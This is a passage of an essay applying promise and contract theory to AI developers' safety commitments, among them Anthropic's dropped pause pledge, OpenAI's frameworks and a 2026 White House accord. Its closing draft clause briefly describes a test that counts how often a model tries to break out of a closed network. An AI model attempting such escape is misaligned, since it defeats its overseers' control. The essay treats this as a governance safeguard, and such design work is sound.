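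### Whether a contract is a promise

Shiffrin's complaint matters only if contracts have something to do with promises, which contract theorists dispute. Klass sorts these theorists into two groups. One group explains contract law by the moral duties the parties already have. The law might enforce the duty to perform or to make up for not performing. It might instead support the wider custom of keeping agreements, or at least avoid damaging it. The other group thinks contract doesn't depend on promising but resembles it, because both let people take on new duties by intending to, moral duties in promising and legal duties in contract.

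The best-known member of the first group is Charles Fried, who published *Contract as Promise* in 1981. He argued that people are freer if they can commit themselves, since others can then count on them and make more ambitious plans. A promisor deliberately invokes a convention that gives the other person moral grounds to expect performance, so she has to keep her promise. A contract binds because it is a promise.

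One difficulty for Fried is that many people make contracts without promising in this sense, like the customer who telephones his grocer for flour. Michael Pratt points out that someone could even sign a contract while expressly denying that she promises anything. Another difficulty is the remedy, since a law meant to make people keep their promises would presumably order them to do so. Klass thinks even an order would not be enough, because Ben bargained for a willing driver.

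Randy Barnett, whose *Contract Is Not Promise* responds directly to Fried's book, belongs to the second group. He holds that a contract transfers a legal right, so courts should enforce it when, and only when, the parties showed that they meant to be legally bound. Many economists reach a similar position because they think people usually know their own interests better than judges do. These views explain deeds well, but they don't explain why the law sometimes binds people who didn't know they were making a contract.

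Bagchi, in *Separating Contract and Promise* (2011), reverses Fried's argument. She accepts that contracts are promises of a kind, but thinks that making a promise enforceable removes much of what makes a private promise valuable. If Ann promises Ben a lift, her promise is enough reason for her to drive, and he can rely on it alone. If she is also liable for damages, avoiding them might have been reason enough to drive, so when she arrives, neither of them can be sure that she would have come for the promise alone. For Bagchi, a private promisor gives the other person's interests at least as much weight as her own, while a contract keeps their interests separate.

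Dori Kimel's related point about trust is that people show something about their attitudes when they keep their promises to each other, but the threat of a lawsuit obscures it. The experiments on binding pledges had the same problem, since a forced payment reveals little about the person paying. Kimel also sees an advantage in obscuring people's attitudes, because it lets them do business without having to form a personal relationship. Daniel Markovits treats contract as a kind of promise, but he too observes that its norms differ from those people expect in close relationships.

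Bagchi's argument is most convincing when the legal penalty is large. If Ben could claim only £45, and Ann gives up a day's wages to drive him, he can see that the £45 wasn't her reason for coming. People can also have two sufficient reasons and act on the better one, as parents do who feed their children out of love in a country where neglect is a crime. Klass is sceptical about the veil, though he mentions one experiment that supports a similar worry. Some Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, and the fine apparently weakened the parents' sense that they ought to be on time.

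Even Bagchi wants the law to step in for some private promises. For promises between people who are close, she would let courts compensate the promisee for what he lost by relying on the promise, but not for the value of the promised act. Ben could recover the cost of his wasted train ticket, and Ann would still be free to keep her promise for its own sake. When a promisor is much more powerful than the promisee, as employers usually are, Bagchi wants more enforcement. An employer who can get what she wants from her staff with an informal assurance has no incentive to offer them a contract, and she remains free to break her word. Bagchi calls such assurances false private promises.

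Klass thinks theorists needn't choose between the two groups. On his "compound theory", contract law imposes duties on people who make exchanges, whether or not they were thinking about the law, and also lets people create legal duties on purpose. That seems to describe correctly how courts behave. It also means no single comparison between contracts and promises will fit every contract.

### Where a contract is firmer than a promise, and where it is looser

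The legal rules for release make a contract at least as firm as a promise. Ann can't cancel either by herself, and Ben may need a deed or a third party's consent to release her from a contract, when he could release her from a promise by text message. But if Ann gets a better offer, she can break the contract and settle the legal claim in full by paying Ben £45, while the promise would still require her to drive. In practice, then, a contract is looser than a promise where damages cost the promisor less than performing would, and firmer where a court will order performance.

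Contracts also differ from promises in which events end them. If Ben seriously defaults, Ann can end the contract, but his default would not free her from an independent promise. Shiffrin cites the philosopher Bernard Williams's observation that people who make informal promises should often adjust their expectations when keeping one becomes unexpectedly hard. Kimel goes further and suggests that a promisee in a close relationship usually has a duty to release the promisor if the promise has become especially burdensome. Bagchi objects that this helps only promisors with a good objective reason, not those whose values have simply changed. Courts are less accommodating about hardship. They excuse a party when performance becomes impossible or close to it, but otherwise hold her to the risks she took on, even if she had no idea how expensive they would be.

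Legal force doesn't clearly give Ann a stronger moral reason to drive, and if Bagchi is right, it may displace the moral reason she already had. Between companies, legal force may be the only reason to perform. Klass asks, without answering, whether two corporations owe each other any moral duty to perform when the officers of each know that both put their shareholders first. Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott have suggested that artificial persons are subject only to the morality that the law requires of them. If so, a company's bare promise would have no weight until it was turned into a contract.

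A contract gives Ben the stronger remedy, since he can go to court and a disappointed promisee usually can't. But a court will generally order Ann only to pay him £45, while he could expect a promisor to apologise, explain herself and find him another way to the airport.

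## What AI developers have committed to, and who can release them

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems have made many public commitments about safety, most of them outside any contract. If Schwartz and Scott are right that artificial persons are subject only to the morality the law requires, these commitments have little moral weight. But companies make such commitments to gain people's trust, and people feel betrayed when a company drops one. The questions about Ann's lift therefore apply here too: to whom does the developer owe the commitment, who can end it, what event ends it, and what follows a breach?

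### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones. The policy paired levels of AI capability with precautions, such as stronger protection against theft and misuse. If Anthropic couldn't have the precautions for the next level ready before its models reached it, it would pause their development and deployment.

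Anthropic had two ways out of its commitments. One was to revise the policy, which it had always said it would update. The board of directors could approve a change without anyone else's agreement, but it first had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors, and the company had to publish the change before acting on it.

Anthropic's other way out of its commitments depended on what rivals did, and it appeared in a footnote. In 2023 the footnote covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was much broader and let Anthropic lower its own precautions if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent precautions. In that case, Anthropic committed to pressing the US government to regulate.

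On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 and dropped the commitment to pause. It now separates the precautions it will take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends to the whole industry. For example, security good enough to stop a government from stealing a model has become a recommendation. Anthropic kept the protections it already had. It also committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, and published a list of safety goals, which it describes as "no hard commitments".

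Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's baseline has changed. The company used to start with strong precautions, which it could weaken if rivals didn't match them. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two rules will often give the same result when everyone knows what the rivals are doing.

The two rules have different results when every company adopts the same one. If each company takes strong precautions *unless* the others don't, they all start with strong precautions and none has an excuse to drop them. If each takes strong precautions only *if* the others do, they can all do nothing without breaking their word, just as Mike and Jane could both ignore Fido after exchanging conditional promises. Anthropic's rule would still require a company with a clear lead to act, but no company has a clear lead in a close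 race.

### Karnofsky's defence and the critics' reply

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. He says a voluntary pause was never one of their main purposes. He wanted them to push companies to work on precautions, to try out rules that governments might later impose, and to build agreement about the risks. He thinks the policies could do this without being ironclad, since a company will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard it has set itself.

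Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic paused alone, it would look alarmist and its rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity. He also thinks the old policy distorted the company's judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic into a pause it thought pointless, so its staff were under pressure to conclude that the model hadn't crossed it. And the company couldn't meet some of its own requirements. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to secure those models against state-backed attackers by then without pausing or nearly pausing.

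A threshold that Anthropic did act on shows the same problem. In May 2025 it switched on stronger protections because it could no longer show convincingly that the risk of misuse was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused when it could no longer show the risk was low would have had little evidence to persuade others to pause too.

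One critic reports having heard from Anthropic employees, on more than a dozen occasions, that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus had his crew tie him so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The critic had been asking about an earlier, vaguer assurance that Anthropic wouldn't push forward the capabilities of AI, and the employees pointed to the policy as the explicit commitment to hold Anthropic to. Another critic had expected Anthropic to adjust its precautions as it learned more, but not to remove the pause, and says that people had chosen careers in reliance on it. Karnofsky guesses that there is some truth in such claims, but he has seen few specifics about who promised what or who relied on it.

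Part of the dispute comes from people using "clear" and "firm" in different senses. A defender of the policy said it had made clear when Anthropic would pause. A critic answered that the condition that really mattered was whether the company's leaders still thought a pause was a good idea, since they could change the policy if they didn't. The policy could have fairly definite conditions, which was the defender's point, and still be very easy to leave, which was the critic's.

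### A resolution, a promise, or something in between

If the policy was only a resolution, Anthropic wronged nobody by dropping it. Publishing it wouldn't change that, since someone who announces she will run a marathon hasn't promised to run it. Anthropic might still have shown weakness of will in Holton's sense, if it revised the policy unreasonably. A commitment to pause is most useful when a company is tempted to race ahead, and competition is the main reason Anthropic gives for dropping this one.

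Karnofsky could reply that the policy stopped serving its purpose once it became clear that governments wouldn't base strict regulation on it. Holton accepts that as a reason to reconsider, as long as the temptation didn't produce the new belief. A company that profits from carrying on can't easily rule that out, though it could still be right.

Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, not a resolution. That seems to mean "we promise not to", which is enough for a promise on Klass's definition, provided that somebody received it.

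It is hard to say who could have released Anthropic from its promise, because the company named no promisee. If it made the promise to the public, millions of people held a claim, and none of them could cancel it for the others. If it made the promise to its employees, or to people deciding whether to work there, each of them could in principle have released it individually. Nobody seems to have thought Anthropic needed their release, which suggests that both sides believed the company had kept the power to withdraw.

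The published text therefore looks most like a promise with a reserved right to withdraw. Such a promise is coherent. Reinach allowed for promises that the promisor may revoke, and Queenie had a similar understanding with Rom about their walk. Anyone who relied on Anthropic's policy could have read that the board might change it.

Such a promise risks becoming what contract lawyers call illusory. Anthropic's was slightly better, because while the policy was in force, the company would have broken it by training a dangerous model without the required precautions or by changing the rules in secret. In effect, it promised either to pause or to announce that it no longer would. This resembles Holmes's idea that a party to a contract promises either to perform or to pay damages, except that making an announcement is a much lighter burden than paying damages and compensates nobody.

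An employee who told a worried listener that Anthropic was tied to the mast was giving an assurance that the company's written policy didn't support. Odysseus couldn't untie himself because his crew held the ropes and had orders to ignore him, but Anthropic's policy gave no one the power to stop the company from changing it. On Scanlon's principle, deliberately giving people an assurance that they want can create a duty to them, so some employees may have made firmer promises in conversation than the company made in writing. Their authority to bind Anthropic is doubtful, but if they lacked it, they misled people about how far the company was bound.

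Williams and Freund say that Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct it. I think this is the strongest complaint against the company, and it would hold even if dropping the pause was the right decision.

They nevertheless came round to the new version after a rather negative first reaction. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would actually pause, and they prefer honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow. Honesty is better than a secret breach, but a promise still binds even if nobody expected the promisor to keep it, and telling the promisee that you are going to break it doesn't release you. Anthropic's candour excuses it only because the company had reserved the right to withdraw.

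### When a rival's conduct changes the duty

OpenAI included a counterpart to Anthropic's footnote in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI reserved the right to lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It could do this only if it publicly acknowledged the change, judged that the change wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

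Under a clause like this, a rival's conduct lets the company choose whether to end its duty, rather than ending it automatically. A serious breach of contract similarly lets the innocent party decide whether to carry on. But here the rival hasn't breached anything, and the company doesn't owe its safeguards to the rival. Suppose Ann promised Ben, who gets nervous in cars, that she would keep to the speed limit unless other drivers were speeding. A stranger could then free her from her promise by speeding, without knowing she had made it, and Ben would have no say.

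Ann would also be the one to judge whether anybody was speeding. Developers are less able to judge each other, because they know little about each other's unreleased models. Karnofsky gives this as a reason for not making Anthropic's commitments depend more heavily on what competitors do. A company that wants to relax its safeguards may also find it easy to believe that its rivals are behaving badly.

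OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the other developer limits how far it can lower its safeguards, but that limit depends on how careless the other developer is. Suppose, with invented scores, that OpenAI's safeguards rate eight out of ten and a rival releases a dangerous system with safeguards that rate three. OpenAI could lower its safeguards to four and still meet the condition. The only other limit would be its own judgment about the overall risk.

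Rivals can also trigger stricter duties. In version 3.0, Anthropic commits to making a significant effort to match a competitor's precautions if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and can match them at a similar cost. If several companies made this commitment, one careful developer could raise the standard for all of them, but only where the others could match its precautions at a similar cost.

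OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a more drastic example, often called the "stop and assist" clause. The charter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that AGI development would end in a race with no time for adequate precautions, so it committed to stop competing with any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping that project. It suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

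If a rival met this description, OpenAI would presumably owe it the help, and the rival could decline it. It is less clear that the rival could also let OpenAI keep competing, since stopping was meant to protect everyone else from a race. Hart's case of the aged mother raised a similar question about a person who benefits from a promise made to someone else, although in that case everyone knew who the promisee was. OpenAI's promisee is unknown until a rival meets the condition, and OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is close enough, or safety-conscious enough, to meet it. If OpenAI always judged that its rivals fell short, it could keep competing without ever breaking the commitment.

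### Commitments to governments

Developers have also made commitments in groups, usually at a government's request. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) says that the administration "secured voluntary commitments" from seven companies in July 2023 and that eight more joined that September. The first seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* describes the commitments as non-binding and notes that they applied only to future models more powerful than those already available.

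These commitments look more like parallel promises than an agreement. Each company told the government what it would do, as each of the five households might separately promise Nora not to light its stove. If Meta had dropped out, Google would still have been committed. The companies also said their commitments would last until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

Whether the government could release the companies sooner depends on who the promisee was. If the companies owed the commitments to the presidency, President Trump acquired the power to release them when he took office in January 2025, although he hadn't asked for the commitments and took a very different view of regulation. If the companies owed the commitments to the American public, and the administration only acted on its behalf, he could release them only for the public's good. Ann was in the same position when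 she accepted a promise for her aunt.

A 2025 study by Jennifer Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into detailed criteria and scored 16 companies against them, based on what the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy to steal a trained model. The average score there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

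A company that scores zero in this study may still have kept its promise. It might guard its weights well but say little about how, because the details would help a thief. But a promisee who can't tell whether the promise has been kept can't easily complain or decide about release. We also can't tell from the scores whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour, since the study had no comparison group of similar companies that hadn't made them. Companies sometimes hold back for reasons of their own. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a model over safety concerns, according to a BBC report cited in MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). Outsiders can't easily tell whether it felt bound to do so or merely thought it wise.

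In May 2024, 16 companies made further commitments at an international summit in Seoul. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* lists Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI among them. The companies committed to publishing how they would measure the risks of their most advanced models. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said that in extreme cases they had also committed to "not develop or deploy AI models if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated".

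Anthropic also signed this pledge, and couldn't cancel it by rewriting its own policy. If Ann has promised Ben and Carla the same lift, Ben can't release her from her promise to Carla, and Ann can't release herself by changing her diary. So Anthropic may still have had a duty to hold back dangerous models after February 2026. But the companies at Seoul were to set their own thresholds for unacceptable risk. A company that can move its threshold can change what the pledge requires of it, which comes close to a reserved right to withdraw.

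### A pledge to match a pledge

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged that his company would do the same. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, both companies said the evaluators would have "employee-like access".

It isn't clear that Amodei and Altman made an agreement about evaluators. Amodei didn't make his commitment depend on Altman's, so he was already committed when Altman replied. If Altman meant that OpenAI would do the same thing, each company made an independent promise, and OpenAI would have to keep its own even if Anthropic withdrew. If he meant that OpenAI would do it for as long as Anthropic did, Anthropic's withdrawal would free OpenAI, but Anthropic would still be bound if OpenAI withdrew.

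On either reading, somebody has a reason to act straight away, which is an advantage over two promises that are each conditional on the other, though it depends on one company being willing to go first. Neither reading meets Gilbert's requirement for an agreement, because neither man expressed willingness to accept a plan *together* with the other. If OpenAI let its evaluators go, Amodei could criticise it, as anyone could, but he would have no special standing to demand them back unless Altman had made the pledge to him in particular.

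### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six company leaders signed a one-page document that is, at least in name, a joint commitment. It is titled the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.) Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

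Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reported that the accord has no legal weight, but that Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". As Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text, it has four layers. Each company is to:

- "implement robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
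- "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the controls;
- "designate" an independent committee of its board to oversee all of this.

These verbs are strong, but how far they bind depends on the words around them. Republic World took the document to "mandate" the four layers. CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* used "urged" and "asked", and Eastland noted that companies "should" implement the layers. Someone who says people should give to charity hasn't promised to give anything. The signatories went further in a later sentence, writing that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". They also wrote that the companies "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices".

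Seven people who sign the same page after lunch easily meet Gilbert's requirement that everything be out in the open. It is less clear whether they expressed willingness to be committed *together*. The title suggests that they did, but "each of our companies" could describe six separate commitments with the same content. Six friends who each resolve to take up running and announce it in one message haven't thereby agreed with one another to run.

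The signatories also declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which fits separate commitments better than a joint one. Rom thought he could demand that Queenie keep walking, but Google probably would not think itself entitled to demand that Meta hire an auditor. The promise to hold regular meetings is different, since no company can hold one by itself. The companies therefore most likely made a joint commitment to meet and six parallel commitments to the four layers.

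It matters which reading is right, because on Gilbert's view no party can leave a joint commitment on its own unless the parties have arranged otherwise. The companies might say that they did so by calling the accord voluntary. But "voluntary" can mean that nobody forced the companies to sign, which is true of nearly every promise, or that they may leave whenever they like. People who call the accord voluntary often seem to mean only that no law requires it, which doesn't settle whether a company could leave without wronging the others.

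Trump's part is also unclear. He told reporters that he had "signed it as president". If he is a party to a joint commitment, the companies would need his consent, as well as each other's, to rescind it. If he is the promisee, he could release them alone. If he signed as a witness, his consent is neither necessary nor sufficient to release them. The text gives him nothing to do, which suggests that he is not a party on the same footing as the companies, but he could still be the promisee, since a promisee need not have a task.

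The accord mostly changes who can end the commitments that developers had already made. The Center for AI Safety thinks that its four layers don't go much further than what the leading developers had already undertaken. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, had both said that they would bring in outside evaluators. Each was apparently free to reverse that decision alone, but if the accord is a joint commitment to the four layers, neither is free to do so now. The Center considers the regular meetings more important, which might let rivals discuss safety without breaking competition law.

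The signatories set no penalties for a breach and left most of the standards for themselves to decide. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, complained that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety", and Jeannie Paterson of the University of Melbourne warned that they might adopt only minimal safeguards. Even if a commitment is hard to leave, it can require very little of a company that decides for itself what counts as keeping it.

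At first the accord had no deadlines, so a company that had done nothing could always say that it hadn't got round to it yet. On 3 December 2026 the companies met the White House's AI task force, led, as Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported, by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. They settled several dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives from a White House statement:

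| By when | What the companies are to do | The White House's verb |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | "agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | "will aim" |

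The dates make it possible to identify a breach, since a company that has no auditor on 1 January will have failed to do what it agreed to do. "Will aim" is weaker, because a company that tried to convene its committee and couldn't would have kept its word. These verbs are also the White House's, so they are better evidence of what the government thought the companies had undertaken than of what each company meant to undertake. The dates didn't make the accord legally enforceable. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report from the day of the meeting that still calls it "nonbinding".

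### Whom a developer could ask for release

The table gives the most plausible answers for each commitment. Several are uncertain, usually because the developer never said who the commitment was to.

| Commitment | To whom the developer owes it | Who can end it | What event ends or changes it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause, 2023 to 2026 | The public, or people who relied on it | Anthropic's board | A rival that passed a threshold without equivalent precautions | Criticism and lost trust |
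| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | The public, if anyone | OpenAI | A rival's release of a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Criticism and lost trust |
| OpenAI's "stop and assist" clause, 2018 | A qualifying rival, the public, or both | In practice, OpenAI | The duty begins when a rival qualifies | Criticism, perhaps from the rival too |
| White House commitments, 2023 | The US government or the public | The government, if it is the promisee | Regulation of the same issues | Criticism, and low scores from researchers |
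| Seoul commitments, 2024 | The host governments or the public | Unclear | A company can change its own thresholds | Criticism |
| Embedded evaluators, 2026 | The public | In practice, each company | Perhaps, for OpenAI, Anthropic's withdrawal | Criticism |
| White House accord, 2026 | The other signatories, if it is joint; otherwise the president or the public | All the signatories together, if it is joint | None stated, though it may become law | No set penalty |

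Usually the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it, but the maker can't simply withdraw. Anthropic's policy reversed this, because Anthropic could withdraw its commitment to pause but nobody outside the company could release it. The lack of anyone to release it matters if the company wants to leave with a clear conscience, even though it can withdraw without permission. Liberman thinks that someone who makes a promise to their brother has to ask him before breaking it, even if he is very accommodating. Anthropic explained itself to the public at length, but the public had no way to grant or refuse a release.

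A company could ask smaller groups, such as employees who joined because of its policy, whether they would mind if it dropped the commitment. But each employee could give up only their own claim, and those who own shares in the company may share its reasons for wanting to be released. The people with the most to lose from a dangerous model also mostly work elsewhere, so asking employees would leave them out.

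Governments can answer too, but a promisee's power to refuse release protects nobody if she wants what the promisor wants. Nora was very likely to hold her neighbours to their promise when her asthma was her only concern, and much less likely once she was paying for their gas. Trump had said he would do nothing to "stifle" AI. If the president was the only promisee and the companies came to see the four layers as a burden, they might need only one conversation with him to be released.

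Requiring all the signatories to consent before the accord could be dropped wouldn't help much either, if they were all under the same pressure. Five of the six compete to build the most capable models, and Nvidia sells them chips. A foreign rival catching up could give all of them a reason to drop the accord at the same time. A signatory that sold audits instead of models would be much harder to persuade to drop it.

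## Whether developers could give up the power to withdraw

An auditor could refuse to release developers from a commitment only if the developers had first given it that right. A developer that wanted to bind itself as Ann bound herself to Ben would need someone outside the company to accept its promise, insist that the promise be kept, and decide whether to release the developer from it. The developer would also have to give up any power to release itself.

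Anthropic can still withdraw its latest precautions. In November 2026 the company postponed training its next model until January so that it could better protect the model against theft and make it behave more reliably as intended. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that it also planned to try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on its successors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls such steps voluntary and hopes to "formalize" them over time. For now, Anthropic could start training without anyone else's permission. Amodei adds that the company would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely. This is a conditional resolution, and nobody outside Anthropic can establish that its condition has been met.

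### Six places to put the release

The table shows who would hold Ben's powers under each of the main proposals.

| Route | Who can demand that the developer keep its word | Who can release it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pledges | The other developers, if they made the pledges to each other | Each developer, or all of them together |
| A contract between developers that names a beneficiary | The other developers and the beneficiary | All the developers, with the beneficiary's consent once it has accepted |
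| An outside body with a deposit or a veto | That body | That body |
| Trustees or a board committee | The trustees, through the directors they elect | The board, unless the charter requires the trustees' consent |
| Public statements policed by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The FTC | The developer, by announcing a change in advance |
| A statute | A regulator or attorney general | The legislature, and sometimes the regulator |

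Matching pledges are the easiest to obtain, because they require nothing of a developer until its rivals join. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks developers' commitments, recommends them for steps that would be expensive and ineffective if only one developer took them. It says the developer should commit to acting if it gets assurance that all the other leading developers will too, and should explain how it could get that assurance. Without the explanation, each developer can wait for the others. A custodian could supply the assurance by collecting signed pledges and declaring them in force when the last one arrives.

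Making each pledge conditional on the others solves the problem of going first, but it doesn't settle who can end the pledges afterwards. If the pledges stay conditional, one developer's withdrawal frees all the others. If they become unconditional, each developer has made an ordinary public promise, and may think it can drop that promise as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

A contract between the developers could name a beneficiary, such as a charity that studies AI accidents. Once the charity had accepted, the developers would need its consent to cancel. The charity might still struggle to get a useful remedy, though. It loses no money when a developer trains a model too early, so ordinary damages could be close to nothing. If it found out about the training in time, it would do better to ask for an injunction, because a pause is a promise not to do something, and courts are more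 willing to forbid an act than to order someone to perform a service.

### Deposits and vetoes

Money could give an outside body more leverage. For example, a developer could deposit $1 billion with the body, which would keep the money if the developer trained during a pause. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $90 million a day, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). At that rate, the company would take in $1 billion in 11 days. A developer that expected to lose the lead by pausing might forfeit the deposit and keep training, as Ann might pay Ben his £45 and drive Carla instead.

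A larger deposit might be unenforceable under contract law. American courts treat an agreed payment as an unenforceable penalty if it is far larger than any loss it could reasonably cover. A dangerous training run might harm millions of people without causing any loss to the body holding the deposit.

A veto works better if its holder controls something the developer needs. For example, a cloud company could agree to supply the computing power for a large training run only when the outside body has signed. The developer would then depend on others to release it, much as Odysseus depended on his crew. This wouldn't stop a developer with enough data centres of its own, and the cloud company could lose a lot of business by keeping its word.

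### Trustees inside the company

Anthropic already has a possible promisee in its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but in a dispute with the founders about a pause, the trust could count on only three of the board's seven votes. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports, from the company's October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing, that the trust will control a majority of board seats. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, however, the trust directly elects only three directors. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold most of the votes in that group. The trust helps nominate the seventh director, who could break a tie, but a committee that the founders will probably control must consent to that director's appointment or removal.

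The founders may not need the seventh director. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the same filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Even a safe majority would give the trustees power only over who sits on the board, not the power to hold the company to a particular commitment. Anthropic could add that second power by writing into its charter that nobody may weaken a stated pause without the trustees' consent. The trustees would suit this role in one respect, because their share carries no financial rights and they would gain nothing from it by granting a release. But if the founders and employees could take the power away again, a promise to the trust would be nearly as weak as a promise Ann made to herself.

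### Turning public statements into enforceable ones

American law bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC has long used the ban against companies that break their published privacy policies. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, observes that the agency could punish developers in the same way for breaking their public commitments in the White House accord.

Customers can also sue over misleading claims. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports that a federal magistrate judge in California let part of one such case proceed because Anthropic's advertising was "plausibly misleading". That case is about how much use customers got from the top versions of Claude, and a promise to pause training is much less connected to what customers pay for.

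A more basic limitation of deception law is that it punishes a mismatch between what a company says and what it does, which the company can remove by changing what it says. For example, a developer that announces on Monday that it will no longer pause does not deceive anyone by starting training on Tuesday.

Regulators might borrow a partial remedy from privacy law. In 2004 the FTC accused Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, of unfairly applying a loosened privacy policy to information it had collected under a stricter one. Similarly, a regulator might stop a developer from relaxing its rules for a model it had already trained, though the developer could still train its next model under the new rules.

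The FTC comes much closer to Ben's position when it settles a case. The company usually accepts a 20-year order, the agency can seek fines for breaches, and the company must ask the agency for any change. But the FTC needs grounds to accuse the company of breaking the law before it can impose such an order. It may also be a lenient promisee. In December 2025 it set aside a year-old order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, after the Trump administration told it to review orders that burdened AI.

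### What statutes take out of developers' hands

A statutory duty doesn't depend on a developer's promise, so the developer can't end it by withdrawing one. Whether only the legislature can release the developer depends on what the statute requires.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The legislature would have to repeal the law to end that duty, but each developer writes its own framework and may weaken it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic received in revenue every 16 minutes in early 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, is much the same.

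A developer can also choose which document the law holds it to. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for SB 53 alongside its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. Congress can also release developers from a state law by overriding it. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, which would prevent this.

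The EU AI Act has a procedure that resembles making a promise. If the European Commission has serious concerns about one of the most powerful models, it can open talks with the developer, who may offer to take particular precautions. The Commission can then make the offer binding by a formal decision, after which the developer can't withdraw it by editing its website. But the Act mainly covers models that developers put on the European market, so it would do less about a model that a company kept for its own research.

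Amodei proposes that an American law cover research models too. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* says his plan would let the government block models it considered unsafe, and that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a successor. The government would decide when a blocked model could go ahead. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders propose instead to ban "superintelligent" AI permanently. Only Congress could then release developers from the ban. Congress is harder to lobby in secret than an agency, but much slower to correct a mistake.

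### A clause for five developers

Until a legislature acts, developers could try to write the promisee's powers into a contract. Suppose five developers, here called Alder, Birch, Cedar, Elm and Oak, want to bind themselves to pause if a model fails a test. They need an *assessor*, an independent organisation that runs the test, and a *guardian*, a separate charity that receives their promises. A short draft might read:

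1. Each developer promises the guardian that it will follow these rules. The promises take effect when all five developers and the guardian have signed.
2. Before a developer uses its newest model to build a successor, the assessor runs the model 1,000 times on a closed network. The model fails if it tries to break out in more than one run.
3. If the assessor certifies a failure, all five developers stop training models larger than the one that failed. They may continue safety research and go on serving customers.
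4. Only the guardian may lift the pause, for one developer or for all. It may do so if the assessor certifies that the developer's own newest model has passed, or if the guardian publishes its reasons for thinking the test mistaken.
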